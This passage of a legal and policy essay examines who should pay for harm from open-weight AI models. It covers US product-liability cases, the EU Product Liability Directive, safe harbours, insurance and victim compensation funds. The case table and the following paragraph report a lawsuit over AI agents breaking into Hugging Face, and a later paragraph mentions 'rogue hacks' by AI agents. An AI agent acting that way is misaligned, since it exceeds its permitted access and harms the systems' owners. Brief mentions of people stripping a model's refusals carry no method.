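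The decision that Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls "a complete game-changer" may help people injured by open-weight models less than that phrase suggests. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) point out that the court relied on earlier cases in which the outcome depended on where the alleged harm originated. The judge accepted claims about the design of the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not claims about the ideas a chatbot expresses. A file of weights has no sign-up page and can't check anyone's age. Whoever builds an app with it makes those design choices, so a plaintiff suing the original developer would need to find a defect in the model itself. One alleged defect of this kind is that Stability AI trained its first model on child abuse imagery.

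In one respect, downloaded weights resemble an ordinary product more than ChatGPT does. The user takes a copy away, and the developer has nothing more to do with it.

#### If someone removed the safeguards

A manufacturer usually isn't liable for a defect that someone else introduced later. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker was injured. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker wasn't liable for the altered design, even if it could have foreseen the change. A developer would compare removing a model's refusals to cutting the hole in the gate.

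A plaintiff might prefer *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), in which the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift with a removable overhead guard. There was evidence that the maker had deliberately designed the forklift to work without the guard. Developers publish weights partly so that people can change them, and they know that removing a model's refusals costs little money. But they don't intend this, and many say so in a usage policy, so a judge could be persuaded by either comparison.

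#### What the recent cases are about

| Case | AI involved | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Hosted chatbot | Product and negligence claims allowed to proceed in 2025 |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | Hosted chatbot | Court coordinated 12 cases in February 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting | Hosted chatbot | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case |
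| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's own agents | Suit filed in September 2026 |
| Class action against Stability AI | Open image model, as alleged | No known ruling |

Only the last case concerns a developer that published weights, but the coordinated cases could still establish useful principles. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes them as the start of large-scale product litigation over AI. Plaintiffs in one such case allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequately testing its effects on mental health. If courts decide that developers must test before release, plaintiffs will surely argue that the same duty applies to developers of open models.

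A public-interest law group has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The suit relies on a new California law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the law prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

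That law would do little for most victims of open-weight misuse. It stops a developer from blaming the AI, but the developer of an open-weight model would normally blame whoever misused it.

### Should releasing weights count as a dangerous activity?

Some activities make people liable for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution and sold no defective product. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. American courts generally ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

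Publishing weights would often fail the test for an abnormally dangerous activity, which requires that the activity be uncommon and that it remain dangerous even when everyone takes care. Hugging Face hosts about three million models, so publishing weights is common, although releasing a model with advanced hacking skills still isn't. The second requirement is harder to meet, because most of the harm discussed here wouldn't happen if all users behaved responsibly. American courts have generally refused to treat selling guns as abnormally dangerous for much the same reason, since the danger comes from how the buyer uses the gun.

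A legislature could make the developer strictly liable, so that victims wouldn't have to prove it had been careless. The developer would then have to consider the full expected harm before publishing. But a developer that gives its model away receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a release is worth $50 million to the public, causes $10 million of expected harm and earns the developer $5 million. The public is better off with the model, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $5 million and wouldn't release it.

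Without liability, a developer may publish a model that should have been withheld. If the same model were expected to cause $100 million of harm, the developer would still earn its $5 million by publishing it. Limiting strict liability to very severe harm would be a reasonable compromise, because that is where a wrong decision harms the public most.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want to extend civil and criminal liability to the makers and users of advanced models when people misuse those models. The senators argue this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by AI agents.

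### What changes in the EU on 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. American courts are still debating whether software is a product. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

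The new rules apply only to products that first reach the EU market after that date. Stable Diffusion, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.3 all came out earlier, so national laws based on the 1985 directive still govern claims about them. Under those laws, it is less clear that software counts as a product.

People could still dispute whether the Directive covers a file of weights on its own. The Directive covers software but not information, and its preamble gives the "mere source code of software" as an example of what it excludes. Weights might be excluded too, because they do nothing until a program runs them. However, the Directive also covers components, including intangible ones, and a model inside a chatbot looks very much like a component.

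#### Free models and commercial products

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist or a university that uploads a model will usually be exempt. Meta and Alibaba may not be, because a company can give something away as part of its business. No court has yet decided whether publishing weights to attract customers to a paid service counts as commercial.

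Collecting personal data can also make a supply commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A developer that asks for an email address before each download could therefore lose the exclusion if it uses the addresses for marketing.

When a company builds someone else's model into a product, the result depends on how the model was originally supplied:

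| Who supplied the defective model | How it reached the injured person | Who may be liable under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, non-commercially | In a company's product | The company |
| Developer, as part of its business | In another company's product | Both, each for the full amount |
| Developer, as part of its business | Downloaded and run at home | The developer |
| Hobbyist, non-commercially | Downloaded and run at home | Nobody |

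The first row matters most when the modifier is unknown. If the small company in the earlier example builds its chatbot on a pseudonymous hobbyist's model, an injured customer can claim from the company without finding the hobbyist. The company therefore has a strong reason to check where its model came from. This right to claim doesn't help the victim of a fraudster who runs the model at home.

The European Union also has rules for ordinary goods whose manufacturers are missing. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim from an importer or representative inside it. A distributor becomes liable if it can't promptly name one of these businesses. The same rule applies to an online platform, but only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and gives the impression that it supplies the product itself. Hugging Face shows uploaders' names beside their models, so it could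 probably avoid this liability.

#### Which harms count

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or invasions of privacy, so victims of the $10 million fraud would get nothing under it. A woman whose classmates made fake nude pictures of her could claim only if she had suffered medically recognised harm, and she would also have to show that the model was defective.

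Holding the developer liable could be difficult. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some kinds of misuse. The preamble's examples of misuse involve a distracted machine operator and a child, not a criminal. A court might decide that a model, like a kitchen knife, isn't defective just because it helped a criminal.

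If the model is defective, the developer can't use the criminal's involvement as a defence. The Directive gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw in a product. The manufacturer remains liable for the whole loss because the flaw shouldn't have been there. The developer also can't exclude this liability in its licence, whereas American developers rely on disclaimers.

Victims also get some help proving their case. A court can order the developer to disclose documents, and can presume that the model was defective if the developer refuses. When an AI system is too complex for the victim to prove exactly what went wrong, it may be enough to show that a defect was the likely cause. These rules help against a known developer, but a court can't order a pseudonymous modifier to disclose anything.

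#### Modified models

Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market becomes the manufacturer of the new version. With model weights, the person responsible for the defect would often be someone nobody can find. The original developer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the weights.

The developer remains liable for changes within its control, and the Directive defines control to include modifications by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to modify the model, so a plaintiff could argue that a developer using it has authorised every derivative. Lawmakers probably did not mean to go that far, and a court might require consent to a particular change. If so, a usage policy that forbids removing safeguards would help the developer.

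Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change in a product's performance or purpose is "substantial" only if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee it. A developer that foresees the removal of a model's refusals in that assessment might therefore make it harder to treat the person who removes them as a new manufacturer.

### Control, release and safe harbours

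In the July 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert, the founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues that each actor should answer for the decisions it controls. Developers control training, testing and release. Companies that build products control what data and tools the model can access and when a person must approve its actions. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. For example, Drupal's developers aren't responsible for a fraudulent website just because it runs on their software, but they are responsible for how they handle security flaws.

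This principle divides responsibility fairly between people a court can find. When the user is unknown, the user's share goes unpaid, because under this principle the victim cannot claim it from anyone else.

Others emphasise that the developer controls whether to release the weights. MacCarthy calls publishing them a "separate business decision" and argues that it shouldn't change a company's duty to reduce risks. A developer that chooses to give up its power to prevent harm can't fairly use the lack of that power as a complete excuse.

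One of Buytaert's own examples supports this. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for a crash the customer causes, even though the bar doesn't control the car. The comparison is imperfect because a bartender can see that the customer is drunk, while a developer never sees who downloads its model. But a developer can know that the model itself is unusually dangerous. Buytaert accepts that releasing a model that made catastrophe much easier could be "the last moment anyone had meaningful control". He had seen no public evidence of such a model by July 2026, though he thought one would eventually appear.

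The two positions therefore disagree mainly about ordinary harm. Buytaert would leave responsibility for fraud and harassment largely with the user. But he would sometimes let a government block a release that could enable a mass-casualty attack, a stronger step than making the developer pay afterwards.

#### Protection for developers that follow the rules

A safe harbour protects a company from certain legal claims if it meets set conditions. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a safe harbour from competition law in exchange for open-weight releases. Leading American developers want permission to cooperate against threats such as the theft of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal, as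 outlined, doesn't include immunity from lawsuits by victims of misuse.

Public Knowledge (2024), an American consumer-rights group, discussed product liability in its submission to NTIA and raised the idea of a safe harbour for open models based on certification and testing. For example, a developer might let an independent laboratory test what its model could do after someone removed the safeguards. If the model passed and the developer hid nothing, victims couldn't later sue the developer for negligence over the release.

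This would reduce the incentive to keep tests secret. It would also help small developers, which Nobel and colleagues fear litigation costs could drive out. But a model that passed in 2027 might be much more dangerous with the tools of 2032. The developer would still be immune, leaving the victim with no one to sue. The protection would be fairer if it expired, or if protected developers had to pay into a fund for victims.

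The United States has made a similar bargain over vaccines. Since the late 1980s, people injured by common vaccines have generally had to apply to a compensation programme before they can sue the manufacturer. Applicants don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The programme is funded by a vaccine tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

### Paying victims without finding the culprit

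Compulsory liability insurance ensures that there is money to compensate victims when the developer is liable, but it doesn't help them if the law doesn't hold the developer liable. A compensation fund can pay victims even when nobody is liable.

Road accidents show how compulsory insurance and a compensation fund can work together. British drivers must have insurance, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by uninsured or hit-and-run drivers. Insurers finance the Bureau through a levy, so insured drivers ultimately pay for those who are uninsured or can't be traced. This works partly because drivers have to register their cars. People who download models don't have to register, and a fraudster wouldn't buy insurance, so the cost would have to fall on developers or other known companies.

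#### How would an insurer set the price?

The basic premium is simple to calculate:

yearly premium = chance of a claim in a year × average claim + the insurer's costs and profit

Insurance against such harm is difficult to price because nobody knows how likely an attack is. For an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage, the expected cost is $100,000 a year if the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, but $10 million if it is 1 in 100. Car insurers can look at millions of past accidents, while the record of open-weight misuse is short and omits most untraced cases. Insurers may also face many claims at once, because one dangerous model can help criminals in many places.

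An insurer normally protects itself by raising the premium or refusing to renew when a customer becomes riskier. That doesn't work well for published weights, because the danger continues after the policy ends. A lawmaker would need to require cover for a fixed period and make the developer pay for it all before release. Ten years would be a natural choice, because the European Union's Product Liability Directive generally ends a manufacturer's liability ten years after a product reaches the market. If the chance of a $1 billion claim were 1 in 1,000 each year, the premium for ten years would be about $10 million, before accounting for interest and the insurer's costs and profit.

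Alibaba could pay the insurance premium, but a university probably couldn't. Insuring the university's model should cost much less if the model is clearly less dangerous, although somebody would still have to pay for the test that shows this. An insurer might also reward care before release by charging less to developers that filter their training data or release in stages.

No private insurer would promise to cover an unlimited catastrophe. Nuclear power offers one model for the largest risks. International conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant liable regardless of fault, require it to have insurance or other financial security, and allow countries to cap its liability. Governments may pay some of what remains. A similar system for AI would give victims a known defendant who is liable up to the cap, but taxpayers would bear part of the risk that the developer created.

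#### Who would finance a fund?

If a fund fully compensated the victims of the $10 million fraud and then pursued the culprits, it could expect to recover about $10,000 per case, so someone else would have to supply the remaining $9.99 million.

Vaccine makers can add a tax to the price of each dose, but a free model has no price. A charge per download would be unfair because downloads are a poor guide to use. The fund could instead charge developers according to training compute. At $1 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, Meta would have paid $3.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek about $330,000 for V3. The charge would be easy to calculate but would have the same weakness as the EU's compute thresholds.

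A levy on inference and cloud providers would be easier to collect, since they already bill their customers. But hospitals and small businesses that use those services would end up paying for crimes committed by people running models at home. A charge on the revenue of large AI companies would spread the cost more widely, but what a developer pays would depend less on its decisions about releasing models. All of these charges would be hard to collect from a foreign developer with no business in the country.

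The fund would also need rules about whom to compensate. If it covered only harm from open-weight models, victims would need to show that such a model was involved, and a few scam messages rarely contain enough evidence to show this. The fund could avoid this problem by covering certain crimes whatever tool the criminal used. A victim of fake nude images would then receive the same help whether the images came from Stable Diffusion, Grok or Photoshop. But there would be little reason to make AI developers pay for all of this compensation, so much of the money would probably have to come from taxes.

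Under the Directive, European Union member states may use existing schemes or create new ones to compensate people injured by defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. They can fund these schemes with public or private money, but they don't have to set one up.

Compensation doesn't replace deterrence. Gomes observes that liability gives commercial actors an incentive to behave well but does nothing about non-commercial misuse, and a fund that charged every developer the same amount would give even commercial actors little incentive. To deter harm, the fund would need to charge more for releases that tests showed to be dangerous and recover its payouts from developers that hid dangers they knew about.
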